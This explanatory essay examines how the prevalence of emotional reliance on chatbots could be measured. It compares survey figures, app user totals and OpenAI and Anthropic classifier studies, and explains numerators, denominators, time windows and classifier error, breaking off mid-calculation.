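# How many people become emotionally reliant on chatbots, and how could we know?

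## What exactly is being counted?

A person is emotionally reliant on a chatbot when they depend on it for emotional needs and find it hard to do without, and their relationships, wellbeing or obligations suffer as a result. The chatbot can be a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that most people use to look things up or get work done. It can also be a companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, built for relationships or role-play. Charities, universities, AI companies and at least one government have tried to measure the emotional use of chatbots, and their figures differ greatly.

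*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey of American teenagers for the nonprofit Common Sense Media, reports the highest of the widely quoted figures. The lowest is OpenAI's estimate, based on ChatGPT's own traffic, of how many users showed signs of unusual attachment (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, and *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, each report a figure in between. Two more figures come from *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026).

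| Source | Group | What counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Any use of an AI companion | Ever | 72% |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK survey participants | Use for emotional purposes | Past year | 33% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users | Use for any of seven purposes, from entertainment to romance | Past six months | 27% |
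| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Use for emotional support or advice | None set | 10% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Use for companionship | None set | 4% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's weekly users | Signs of heightened emotional attachment | One week | 0.15% |

An average of these six figures would be meaningless. Five of them count people who use a chatbot for some purpose, and most of those people are far from depending on it. Only OpenAI's figure comes close to measuring reliance, but the company's phrase, "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", describes a feeling and leaves open whether the person could do without the chatbot.

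### Use, attachment, reliance and illness

Emotional-support use means turning to a chatbot for comfort or personal advice, however rarely. A man who once asks ChatGPT how to word an apology to his brother can truthfully tell a pollster that he has used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, even if he didn't want company from it and forgot the conversation by the next morning.

In companionship use, by contrast, the chatbot serves as company, whether as a friend or a partner. A night guard might trade insults with a Character.AI pirate to get through the shift, without ever asking it for comfort or much caring if it vanished tomorrow. By Pew's figures, 10% of American adults use chatbots for support or advice and 4% use them for companionship, so at least 6% use them for support or advice but not for companionship.

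Attachment is a felt bond. A widow who has named her chatbot, wishes it good night and would be sad to lose it is attached to it. But if she also sees her daughter twice a week and goes on holiday for ten days without opening the app, she isn't reliant on it. Many users never form such a bond. Researchers at Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center call everyone in their 27% an "AI companion user", but only 36% of that group said they felt emotionally connected to an AI tool. Asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they wouldn't miss it at all. In the full results (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 45% of the group described AI as just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator.

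Suppose a student can't settle after a bad day until she has talked it over with a chatbot. She has stopped calling the friends she used to call, and she sleeps through morning lectures because she was typing until three. She is emotionally reliant on the chatbot, even if she isn't fond of it. One respondent in the Elon survey described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings without judgment, and added, "I don't feel a relationship with it." This answer shows that a person can bring a serious emotional need to a chatbot without feeling any bond, though it doesn't establish that the respondent was reliant.

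Researchers who study attachment and dependence closely also tend to keep them separate. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, a 2026 paper that develops a questionnaire, has one item about feeling no emotional connection with the AI and another about being deeply dependent on it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of risks in AI companionship, counts 25 instances in which emotional dependence appeared alongside some relational harm. In five of them, that harm was attachment. The study still describes attachment as often accompanying dependence, especially as conversations grow more intimate, so the two are related, but a count of one can't be used as a count of the other.

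Dependence can also have nothing to do with emotional needs. Very few of the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) used chatbots for companionship, but the researchers saw possible emotional consequences in the participants' answers to dependence questionnaires, which include an item about feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without a chatbot. Someone who panics because ChatGPT is down the night before an essay is due depends on it for the essay, which may be a problem but is different from emotional reliance.

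Clinical disorder, finally, means a condition that a clinician would diagnose, such as depression or psychosis, whether or not a chatbot had any part in it. A man in a manic episode who has barely slept for four nights and is pouring business plans into ChatGPT is ill, even if he opened his account last week and doesn't rely on it for anything. The student with the missed lectures may have no diagnosable condition. OpenAI counts signs of illness separately. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and noted that some users show signs of more than one type of risk, so its categories overlap. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health issue.

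The groups in the examples above don't form a single scale of severity from asking for advice to being hospitalized. People can be ill without being reliant on a chatbot, or reliant without being attached to it. So we can't use a survey that finds many people asking chatbots for advice to work out how many belong to the other groups.

### What makes a case of reliance

Under the working definition, a person is emotionally reliant on a chatbot only if they meet all three of these conditions. They must depend on it for emotional needs, which excludes someone who panics about writing an essay without it. They must find it hard to do without, which excludes someone who chats every night from habit but hardly notices a week away. And the dependence must harm their relationships or wellbeing, or keep them from meeting their obligations.

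The contentious part of the definition is the requirement that the dependence cause harm. One could reasonably object that if every case is harmful by definition, nobody can ask how often dependence on a chatbot does harm. The requirement also assumes causation. If the student had already drifted away from her friends before she opened the app, the chatbot didn't cause that loss, and a questionnaire filled in on a single day may not distinguish her from someone who lost friends because of a chatbot. But without the requirement, the definition would be far too wide. People depend on their spouses and their dogs for emotional needs and find them very hard to do without, and nobody thinks of this as a condition whose spread needs measuring.

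OpenAI's definition lists nearly the same harms. The company's guide for sorting conversations separates healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships", wellbeing or obligations. This definition is narrower in two ways. The attachment must be exclusive, so a woman who neglects her work to talk to a chatbot every night but also confides in her husband might not qualify. There must also be an attachment, so the definition could miss a person who needs the chatbot without feeling anything for it. However, the sentence in which OpenAI gives the 0.15% figure is looser, since it refers only to potentially heightened attachment and doesn't mention exclusivity or harm. It is hard to tell from the wording alone which of the two the company counted.

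Bengio and colleagues use the term "emotional dependence" for something closer to an illness. It involves intense emotional need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits of thought and feeling such as self-deception and persistent negative feelings. They take this definition from a 2022 paper by Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues, which set out a general scale of affective dependence. The student could easily fall outside this definition, because she knows what she is doing and submits to nobody, even though she has lost her friends and is failing her course. Someone else might meet it through craving and misery alone, while keeping up every friendship and duty.

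The definition matters because figures based on one definition get cited as evidence for another. Bengio and colleagues write that some users have developed, or risk developing, "pathological emotional dependence", and the first evidence they give is OpenAI's 0.15%. But OpenAI wasn't counting craving, submission or self-deception, so its figure isn't an estimate of the condition they describe and may be too high or too low for it.

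Even a perfect count of reliant people would not show how many people chatbots have made worse off. One respondent in the Elon survey wrote that they live in isolation because of health conditions and rely on AI "to fulfill my social needs". Suppose a housebound woman talks to a chatbot for hours a day and would find it very hard to stop. If the conversations displace nothing, because she had nobody else to talk to, she loses nothing and does not count as a case. If she stays up too late talking to it and misses her cousin's weekly call, she does count, but her life may still be better than it was before she had the chatbot. Whether it harms her on balance depends on what she would have without it. A chatbot can also harm someone who doesn't rely on it, for example by giving a single piece of terrible advice.

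### Four choices behind every percentage

Agreeing on a definition doesn't determine the number. Any such figure is a prevalence, meaning the share of a defined group that has a condition at a given time or within a given period, and whoever publishes one has made four choices.

The numerator is the number of people who count as cases. In the Elon survey, using AI for amusement was enough to qualify, and 66% of the 27% who qualified had done so.

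The denominator is the size of the group that the cases are a share of. Gottfried and colleagues found that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, which is 20% of chatbot users, because only about half of adults use chatbots. Figures with different denominators can also be similar by coincidence. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31% of regular users of language models in Britain turn to them for personal and emotional support. The AI Security Institute's 33% doesn't confirm this figure, because it is a share of everyone surveyed, including people who never use chatbots.

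The time window is the period in which the behaviour has to occur, and the threshold is how much of it a person must show to count as a case. The UK AI Security Institute reports that 33% of its participants had any emotional use in the past year, 8% had weekly use and 4% had daily use.

An invented town of 1,000 adults illustrates all four choices. On 31 December, 500 of them use chatbots, and 40 of those have a companion app. Over the past year, 200 people turned to a chatbot for comfort or personal advice at least once. Ninety did so in the past week, and 30 do so every day. Twelve people are emotionally reliant today, and six of them have a companion app. At the start of the year, ten people were reliant. Eight of them no longer are, and ten others have become reliant since, so 20 people were reliant at some point in the year.

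| Choice that changes | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Sought support this year: 200 of 1,000, or 20% | Were reliant at some point this year: 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
| Denominator | Reliant today, among all adults: 12 of 1,000, or 1.2% | Reliant today, among companion-app users: 6 of 40, or 15% |
| Time window | Sought support in the past year: 200 of 1,000, or 20% | Sought support in the past week: 90 of 1,000, or 9% |
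| Threshold | Sought support at least once this year: 200 of 1,000, or 20% | Seek support every day: 30 of 1,000, or 3% |

Each of these percentages is correct, so a journalist using real figures could write either that one in five people in the town leans on AI for comfort or that barely one in a hundred has a problem.

A threshold is easy to state for use, where one can count days, but much harder to state for reliance. People can disagree about how hard "hard to do without" is, and about whether one missed dinner with friends counts as harm. A strict judge who requires a lost job or a broken relationship might accept only two of the town's twelve cases, which gives 0.2%. A lenient judge who accepts a few nights of short sleep might find 40, which gives 4%. Their estimates would differ by a factor of twenty, even though both applied the same definition.

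Incidence, by contrast, is the share of people not reliant at the start of a period who become reliant during it. In the town, 990 people were not reliant on 1 January and ten of them became reliant during the year, so the incidence is 10 in 990, or about 1%. The denominator excludes the ten people who were already reliant because they could not newly become so.

When the numbers are stable and reliance is rare, prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by the average time reliance lasts. If the town has ten new cases a year and each lasts a year, about ten people are reliant on any given day, or 1% of the town. If each case lasted a month, there would be about one, and if each lasted five years, there would be about 50, or 5%. So a prevalence of 1% could mean that many people become reliant for a few weeks each, or that a few people stay reliant for years.

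None of the six published figures measures incidence. The 72% is a lifetime prevalence, so it counts every teenager who had ever used a companion by the day of the survey, including anyone who tried one once out of curiosity and deleted it the same afternoon.

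## What can download counts and user totals tell us?

The largest numbers in this field come from companies and market analysts. Replika reports more than 30 million users, and Microsoft once reported 660 million for Xiaoice, a companion chatbot it launched in China in 2014. These totals describe how widely a product has spread, but how many people they represent depends on what the company or analyst counted.

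### What each figure counts

Suppose a woman installs Replika in January, creates an account and deletes the app after a week. In March she buys a new phone, installs the app again, can't remember her password and opens a second account. In April she starts paying for a subscription. She talks to the chatbot most evenings until June, then loses interest and forgets to cancel.

If a woman downloads Replika twice, registers an account each time, and uses the app in January and from March to June, a firm that counts every install would record two downloads. Replika would record two registered accounts, and may still have both in ten years. She would count as a monthly active user in those five months, and as a weekly active user in any week when she opens the app. If she subscribes, she would count as a paying subscriber for as long as her card works, including the months when she no longer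 thinks about the chatbot.

Apple doesn't publish how often people download an app, and Google Play shows only broad ranges. Analytics firms such as Sensor Tower, Appfigures and AppTweak use models to estimate downloads, and their estimates can differ widely. Appfigures (2025) estimated that ChatGPT had 43 million downloads worldwide in October 2025. *The most downloaded AI apps in 2025* (De Clerck) gives AppTweak's estimate for the whole year as 845.2 million, or about 70 million a month. October may have been a slow month, but the difference is still a reason not to trust either number to within a few per cent.

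The choice of category matters even more. AppTweak counted 2.7 billion downloads for the top 500 AI apps in 2025. Sensor Tower counted 7.5 billion in just the first half of that year (Briskman, 2025, *AI is Everywhere*) because it included every app that mentions AI. Briskman's article ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration of Sensor Tower's chatbot data. A market that looks big and fast-growing helps these firms sell subscriptions, but they would lose customers if their estimates were badly wrong. Their commercial interest therefore probably affects which numbers they publicise more than it affects the numbers themselves.

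Chatbot companies can count their own accounts instead of estimating the total with a model, but they choose which counts to announce and when. According to the Korean journalist 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, OpenAI missed an internal target of a billion users by the end of 2025 and filed confidentially for a share listing in July 2026. A company in that position wants a large user total, but not a large count of people who can't do without its product, so it isn't surprising that companies announce user totals much more often.

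### Where the best-known totals come from

Xiaoice's 660 million users is probably the largest total ever claimed for a companion chatbot. In January 2018, *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reported "more than 100 million unique users". The 660 million figure may have first appeared at a Microsoft product announcement, which Shanghai Daily covered in *Microsoft to give Xiaoice a ‘personality’*. By 1 November 2018, it had appeared on Microsoft's own news site in Spencer's *Much more than a chatbot* (2018), as a count of "online users".

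A change of definition explains the sixfold rise in ten months better than real growth does. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, by Microsoft researchers Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), describes the 660 million as "active users (i.e., subscribed users)" gained since 2014. Xiaoice ran on more than 40 platforms, including WeChat, Weibo and LINE, so someone who subscribed on two of them could easily be counted twice, and someone who subscribed in 2014 and never came back could still be in the total. In May 2019 Microsoft gave a monthly figure of 120 million, or 18% of the 660 million, which Cheng (2019) reported in *Xiaoice gains further commercial traction*.

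Zhou and colleagues also write that Xiaoice formed long-term relationships with many of its users. Their example is a man who started by trying out the chatbot's features and, over about two months, came to prefer it whenever he needed someone to talk to. He might well be emotionally reliant, but we can't tell from the 660 million total how many others were like him.

Replika's user totals differ by a factor of fifteen. In July 2023 the company claimed 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers, according to Kahn's *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (2023). Eleven months later The Star's *Replika CEO* (2024) repeated both numbers without the word "active". The company's claim of over 30 million users appears in MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026). According to an undated profile from 1619 Education, the 30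 million are people who have signed up at some point since the app began.

A quarter of Replika's active users were paying in 2023, compared with about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users now. Replika's users may be more committed, or they may be paying for sexual content, which Replika often puts behind its paywall, according to the same profile. Many people pay for ChatGPT to use it for work. Subscribers want something the free version lacks, but that isn't necessarily comfort.

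The usual figure for Character.AI is 20 million monthly active users. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports chief executive Karandeep Anand's claim that users spend an average of 80 minutes a day chatting with the company's characters. That is close to YouTube's 84 minutes and would come to 40 hours a month.

Outside estimates of time spent are much lower. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) covers 110 platforms, using data from Similarweb, a firm that models web traffic. In its category for apps that mix friendship, role-play and other uses, of which Character.AI is the largest, users made about 16 visits a month of six minutes each, or roughly an hour and a half in total. The data cover websites much better than phone apps, and the figures are averages over many products. Anand's average may also leave out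 people on the days when they don't open the app. The two sources also differ on who the users are. The Decoder reports that half of Character.AI's users are women, while Qian and colleagues estimate that men make up 77% of use in the mixed category.

Products can also rank in the opposite order by time spent than by number of visitors. Qian and colleagues found 29 million monthly visitors to romantic and sexual chatbots and 13 million to the mixed ones. But visitors to the romantic and sexual chatbots came only about three times a month, for five minutes each time. Multiplying visitors by visits and minutes per visit gives the mixed apps almost three times as many total minutes of use. Someone worried about reliance would probably look at the mixed apps first, although heavy use alone doesn't make anyone reliant.

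OpenAI's latest total for ChatGPT is about 1.2 billion weekly users. The company had announced more than 900 million in February 2026, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that the total had passed a billion by 31 July. The Polish trade publication Press.pl had reported the 1.2 billion figure by early October, in *OpenAI*. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, repeated it in an interview on 2 November, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家, and the company was still using it at a press briefing on 2 December. Growth may have stalled over those two months, or it may have continued without reaching the next round number.

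Sensor Tower estimated that the ChatGPT app had a billion monthly users by June, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). OpenAI's figure counts weekly users of ChatGPT, not monthly users of the app, so the two can both be right but neither confirms the other.

### From downloads to people

No one has published a reliable way to estimate from downloads how many people are emotionally reliant on chatbots. The example below illustrates the problem, using an invented total of 200 million downloads across all companion apps and percentages that are all assumptions.

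In the middle case, a quarter of the downloads are repeat installs by people who got a new phone or deleted an app and came back. This leaves 150 million installs. If each person has tried one and a half apps on average, those installs belong to 100 million people. If 80% of them give up within a month, 20 million stay longer. If 5% of those 20 million become emotionally reliant, that makes one million people. The low and high cases use assumptions that seem about as defensible.

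| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 200 million | 200 million | 200 million |
| Repeat installs (assumed) | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Apps per person (assumed) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People who ever installed one | 60 million | 100 million | 150 million |
| Leave within a month (assumed) | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| People who stay longer | 3 million | 20 million | 60 million |
| Reliant, if 1% of those who stay | 30,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
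| Reliant, if 5% of those who stay | 150,000 | 1 million | 3 million |
| Reliant, if 20% of those who stay | 600,000 | 4 million | 12 million |

A total of 200 million downloads is consistent with anywhere from 30,000 to 12 million reliant people, a 400-fold range. Uncertainty about how many people keep using the apps accounts for a factor of twenty, and uncertainty about how many of those people become reliant accounts for another factor of twenty. Perfect data from the app stores would reduce only the first uncertainty, and would not eliminate it.

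The company totals offer a loose check on the first half of the calculation, where the people who stay amount to 1.5% of downloads in the low case, 10% in the middle case and 30% in the high case. Replika's 2 million active users were about 7% of its 30 million sign-ups, although the two figures date from different years. Xiaoice's monthly users were 18% of its subscribers. Both ratios fall inside the range, but they aren't retention rates, because a month's active users include new users who will soon leave.

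The method also counts everyone who leaves within a month as not reliant, but a person could become reliant in three weeks, or delete the app because they were frightened by how much they needed it. And it still includes people who were reliant but have recovered.

### What companion-app totals leave out

Even the 12 million could be too low as an estimate of reliance on chatbots in general, because people can become reliant on a chatbot without using a companion app. If one in sixty of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users used it as a companion, that group would be as large as Character.AI's entire base of 20 million monthly users, and download counts for companion apps would not include them. Many of these people will have installed ChatGPT to get help with homework or emails, and started confiding in it later.

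Qian and colleagues tried to estimate how large this missing part is. Based on studies by OpenAI and Anthropic, they assumed that 3.4% to 39.8% of the use of general-purpose assistants was companion-like. Under that assumption, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and four similar products received 33.9% to 86% of all companion-like visits in early 2025.

Neither end of this range is reliable. The upper end includes small talk and role-play as companion use, so greeting ChatGPT and remarking on the weather could count. The lower end doesn't fit the paper's other figures, which are at least 805 million companion-like visits a month to the general-purpose assistants, out of at least 1.1 billion visits in total. The first figure is 73% of the second. Even at 33.9%, a count restricted to companion apps would miss about a third of the activity it is meant to measure.

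Companion chatbots are also built into other apps. About 150 million of Snapchat's 850 million users talk to its built-in chatbot, according to figures that Qian and colleagues take from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Leaving Snapchat out of a count of companion app users would miss those 150 million people, while counting all its users would include about 700 million who don't use the chatbot. Xiaoice's users on WeChat didn't have to download a companion app.

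### What the totals are good for

A company's count of its active users puts an upper limit on how many people can be reliant on its product at that time. If Replika had 2 million active users in 2023, then at most about 2 million people were relying on it, plus a few who were trying to stay away that month. Duplicate accounts would only make the true number smaller. An analytics firm's estimate of active users gives a weaker limit, since the estimate may be too low. For ChatGPT, the same reasoning gives a limit of 1.2 billion, which is too high to be useful.

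The totals can also show growth, as long as the definition stays the same. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about a third between February and October 2026. The reported number of paying subscribers rose from 50 million to 100 million over roughly the same period, but Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that the first number covered only consumer plans and the second includes businesses. Growth in users also doesn't imply equal growth in reliance, because people who join in a product's fourth year may want it for quite different things than those who joined in its first.

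A user total is most useful when multiplied by the share of users measured in a study, provided that both come from the same time. OpenAI published its 0.15% figure in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million people with signs of heightened attachment. The same percentage of today's 1.2 billion users is 1.8 million. The additional 600,000 depends entirely on the assumption that the share has stayed the same for a year, through several new models and 400 million new users.

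## What do the companies' own chat logs show, and how wrong can the count be?

OpenAI's 0.15% comes from its own chat logs. Logs record what people type, so a count based on them doesn't depend on what users remember or admit. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have both used classifiers to label millions of conversations. A classifier here is a language model instructed to answer one question about a conversation, such as whether the user seems to depend on the chatbot. Employees don't have to read private messages to get the count, but people outside the company can't repeat it.

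### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment. Both figures depend on the company's taxonomy, a guide for sorting conversations that it also uses to teach the model how to respond.

OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that its figures "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change. It also warned that later measurements may not be comparable. If its next figure were 0.3%, we wouldn't know whether more people had become attached or the company had changed its guide.

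The announcement leaves out most of the information needed to judge the number. OpenAI doesn't state how many conversations it examined, how many messages suggesting attachment a user must send to be counted, or whether anyone checked a sample of the flagged users by hand. It gives no error rates for the classifier and no breakdown by age or country. OpenAI does report that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were rating whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, not whether OpenAI had labelled the right users as attached, so their agreement is no evidence for or against the 0.15%.

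In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each, according to Silicon Canals. If that average still held in October, combining the two shares gives an average of about five flagged messages per flagged user that week. Most of these users may have sent about five, or most may have sent one or two while a few sent dozens.

Shortly after the announcement, Platformer wrote in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* that it hoped OpenAI would release updated figures within six months or a year. OpenAI (2026) has since launched regular usage statistics called Signals, but these give shares of messages by topic and purpose and don't measure reliance. They also leave out users who give their age as under 18 or who have opted out of letting the company train on their data.

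### A few users with most of the emotional conversations

Seven months earlier, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) had published a more detailed study of ChatGPT's users, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They built 25 classifiers for emotional content. Five of them check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use or possible dependence. If one of the five flags a conversation, the system runs related classifiers from the other twenty, which detect narrower signs such as a user's distress when the chatbot is unavailable.

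Six of the narrower classifiers look only at what ChatGPT writes. One of them detects when the chatbot calls the user "honey" or "sweetie". A new model that writes more warmly could therefore raise some of the rates even if users' behavior didn't change.

The researchers, who also ran a 981-person trial, applied the classifiers to more than 3 million real conversations from late 2024 onwards. They compared power users of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud, with a random sample of the feature's users. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day counted as a power user for the rest of the study. Power users triggered every classifier more often than controls did, and some more than twice as often.

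The two groups differed much less in what they told the company. In a short survey, 1,743 power users and 2,333 controls gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The survey appeared on ChatGPT's website, but Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey missed people who talked to ChatGPT on a phone and never opened the site. People who saw the survey could also ignore it.

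Phang and colleagues then took about 6,000 power users who held most of their conversations in English and calculated the share of each person's conversations that set off each classifier. On most classifiers, that share was zero or close to it for most people. It rose steeply only in the highest-scoring tenth of users, and for a small number of people it was more than half.

This is good evidence that emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a few people, but it doesn't show how many. The last tenth here is a tenth of a group the researchers had already selected for talking to ChatGPT an exceptional amount, so it might be a tiny fraction of everyone on ChatGPT. Voice users are also unusual. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

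The researchers had both survey answers and classifier results for about 400 people. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend also had more conversations with signs of emotional support-seeking and affection. This is the best evidence that such classifiers detect something real about a person, because none of the other log studies here compares its labels with what the same users report about themselves. However, this result concerns friendship and doesn't show that the classifiers detect reliance.

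The study also followed power users over time. Among those active on at least 14 days, the share of conversations that were emotional stayed flat or fell for most people and rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't determine whether the chatbot or something else in their lives caused the rise. The falls are also hard to interpret, because people were classed as power users on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and many would have returned to their normal habits anyway.

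### What Anthropic found in Claude's logs

Anthropic has published two studies of this kind. In one, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), classifiers labelled 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 as affective. Most of these were requests for relationship advice or personal coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1%, partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage it.

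Anthropic presents the 2.9% only as a measure of emotional-support use, broadly understood. The company didn't analyse the data by user and states that it had not yet studied emotional dependency. It also defined the category fairly narrowly. In a separate sample of about 116,000 conversations, 14% of those that Claude labelled emotionally significant fell outside every affective category, often because the user was asking for medical information or the meaning of a dream. Anthropic deliberately excluded such conversations as requests for information. But they might include a man who asks about the same harmless mole every night because he can't sleep without reassurance.

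Anthropic describes its checks in the *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). Three people labelled 100 conversations, and their labels for the type of affective conversation matched Claude's 84.3% of the time. This supports the 2.9% figure reasonably well but the companionship figure only very weakly, because a random sample of 100 conversations would contain, on average, less than one case of companionship or role-play. The sample wasn't random, since it came from users who had chosen to share data, but 100 conversations are still too few to show how well the classifier handles something so rare.

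The appendix also reports that no affective category had more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample. Anthropic concludes that a few heavy users don't drive its results, but that doesn't follow. If Anthropic had sampled one conversation in fifty, and everyone who used Claude for companionship had ten such conversations in the period, most of them would appear in the sample once or not at all. Those who did appear would average about 1.1 conversations each. The appendix doesn't give the real sampling rate, so the 1.15 figure could reflect either many occasional users or a small group who come back every day.

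The second study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring reliance. It examined 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, mainly for disempowerment, which means that a conversation leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. A transcript rarely shows whether this has happened, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for it. The most common severe potential was for distorted beliefs, found in about one conversation in 1,300.

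They also rated each conversation for four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including attachment and "reliance and dependency". Moderate reliance means that the user has difficulty functioning without the AI and is distressed when it's unavailable. Severe reliance means that the user can't function without it. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Share of conversations | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
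|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

The share of conversations that show reliance varies more than twentyfold depending only on how severe a case must be to count. It is 0.04% if only severe cases count, about 0.25% if moderate ones are included, and about 0.9% if mild ones are too, where someone might only have a habit of checking with Claude.

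The category is also broader than emotional reliance. Many of the users with severe reliance consulted Claude about medical, legal and work problems as well as personal ones, and some asked it whether to shower or eat first. These people are in trouble, but it may have little to do with needing comfort or company. But Sharma and colleagues found that about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed, and these people seem much more likely to fit the definition of emotional reliance.

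To test the classifiers, a human rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The classifier matched the human exactly in 74% of them and came within one step in 96%. The 96% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because moderate and severe are only one step apart. A cheaper classifier had screened the conversations first, and in a separate test it discarded 9% of those that showed at least one of the four conditions at a moderate or severe level.

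One scale was supposed to find users who submit to the AI as an authority. It also wrongly picked up many conversations in which the user gave the orders and made Claude call them "Master".

Complaints may be a poor way to find reliant users. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's judgment or sent messages it had written, often with regret. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations well. The study doesn't report ratings for reliance separately, but people who can't get through the day without Claude may well be among its most satisfied users.

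### Messages, conversations and users

OpenAI's broadest study of its own traffic is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. Classifiers again labelled the messages, and according to Harvard, no one on the research team saw what users had written. The United Nations University reports that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%. According to OpenAI's summary, 11% of use was "expressing", meaning messages that neither ask for anything nor give ChatGPT a task. That category would leave out a woman asking whether to leave her husband but include a student typing "good morning!", so the 11% measures emotional use no better than the 1.9% does.

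The 1.9% is a share of messages, so it doesn't show how many people sent them. Out of 18 billion messages a week, it amounts to 342 million. Those could have come from about 7 million people sending 50 each, or 1% of weekly users, or from 68 million people sending five each, or almost 10%. Commentators have nevertheless used the 1.9% to argue that few people confide in ChatGPT. Silicon Canals, for example, finds such a small share hard to reconcile with the popular picture of lonely people falling for chatbots.

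OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users, while Anthropic's 0.04% for severe reliance is a share of conversations, so the figures don't show that ChatGPT's users are almost four times as reliant as Claude's. The share of users who are reliant can be higher or lower than the share of conversations that show reliance. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, ten of whom are emotionally reliant on it. The other 990 each have four conversations a week, with six messages in each. The ten reliant users might behave in any of three ways.

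| What each reliant user does in the week | Share of users | Share of conversations | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one conversation going for 300 emotional messages | 1% | 0.25% | 11% |
| Has 30 emotional conversations of ten messages each | 1% | 7% | 11% |
| Uses it like everyone else, apart from two emotional messages in one conversation | 1% | 0.25% | 0.08% |

The same ten people account for between 0.25% and 7% of conversations and between 0.08% and 11% of messages. In the first two rows they send the same number of messages, and their share of conversations differs only because some people start new chats more often than others. To convert between shares of people, conversations and messages, we need to know how many emotional conversations and messages each such user has, and none of these studies gives that for the chatbot's users as a whole.

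### From one week to a year

A weekly share of users is similarly hard to convert into a yearly share, because the result depends on how often the same people are flagged. Suppose the same 800 million people use ChatGPT every week of the year. If OpenAI flags the same 0.15% of them each week, the yearly total is 1.2 million people. If it never flags anyone twice, the total is 52 times as large, or about 62 million people, which is 7.8% of users.

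The true figure depends on how many weeks the average flagged user is flagged. If that average were ten weeks, the figure would be 7.8% divided by ten, or 0.78%. Phang and colleagues' results make the upper end unlikely, since some of their power users had emotional conversations more often than not and would surely be flagged week after week. But the typical flagged user may not resemble those power users, and could be someone going through a terrible two weeks after a divorce. OpenAI could settle this by counting how many of the users flagged in one week are flagged again the next.

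### When most of the flags are wrong

All these estimates also depend on how often the classifier makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases. When a condition is rare, precision can be poor even if sensitivity and specificity are excellent.

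Suppose that 0.1% of 800 million users are emotionally reliant, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. These assumptions are rather generous.

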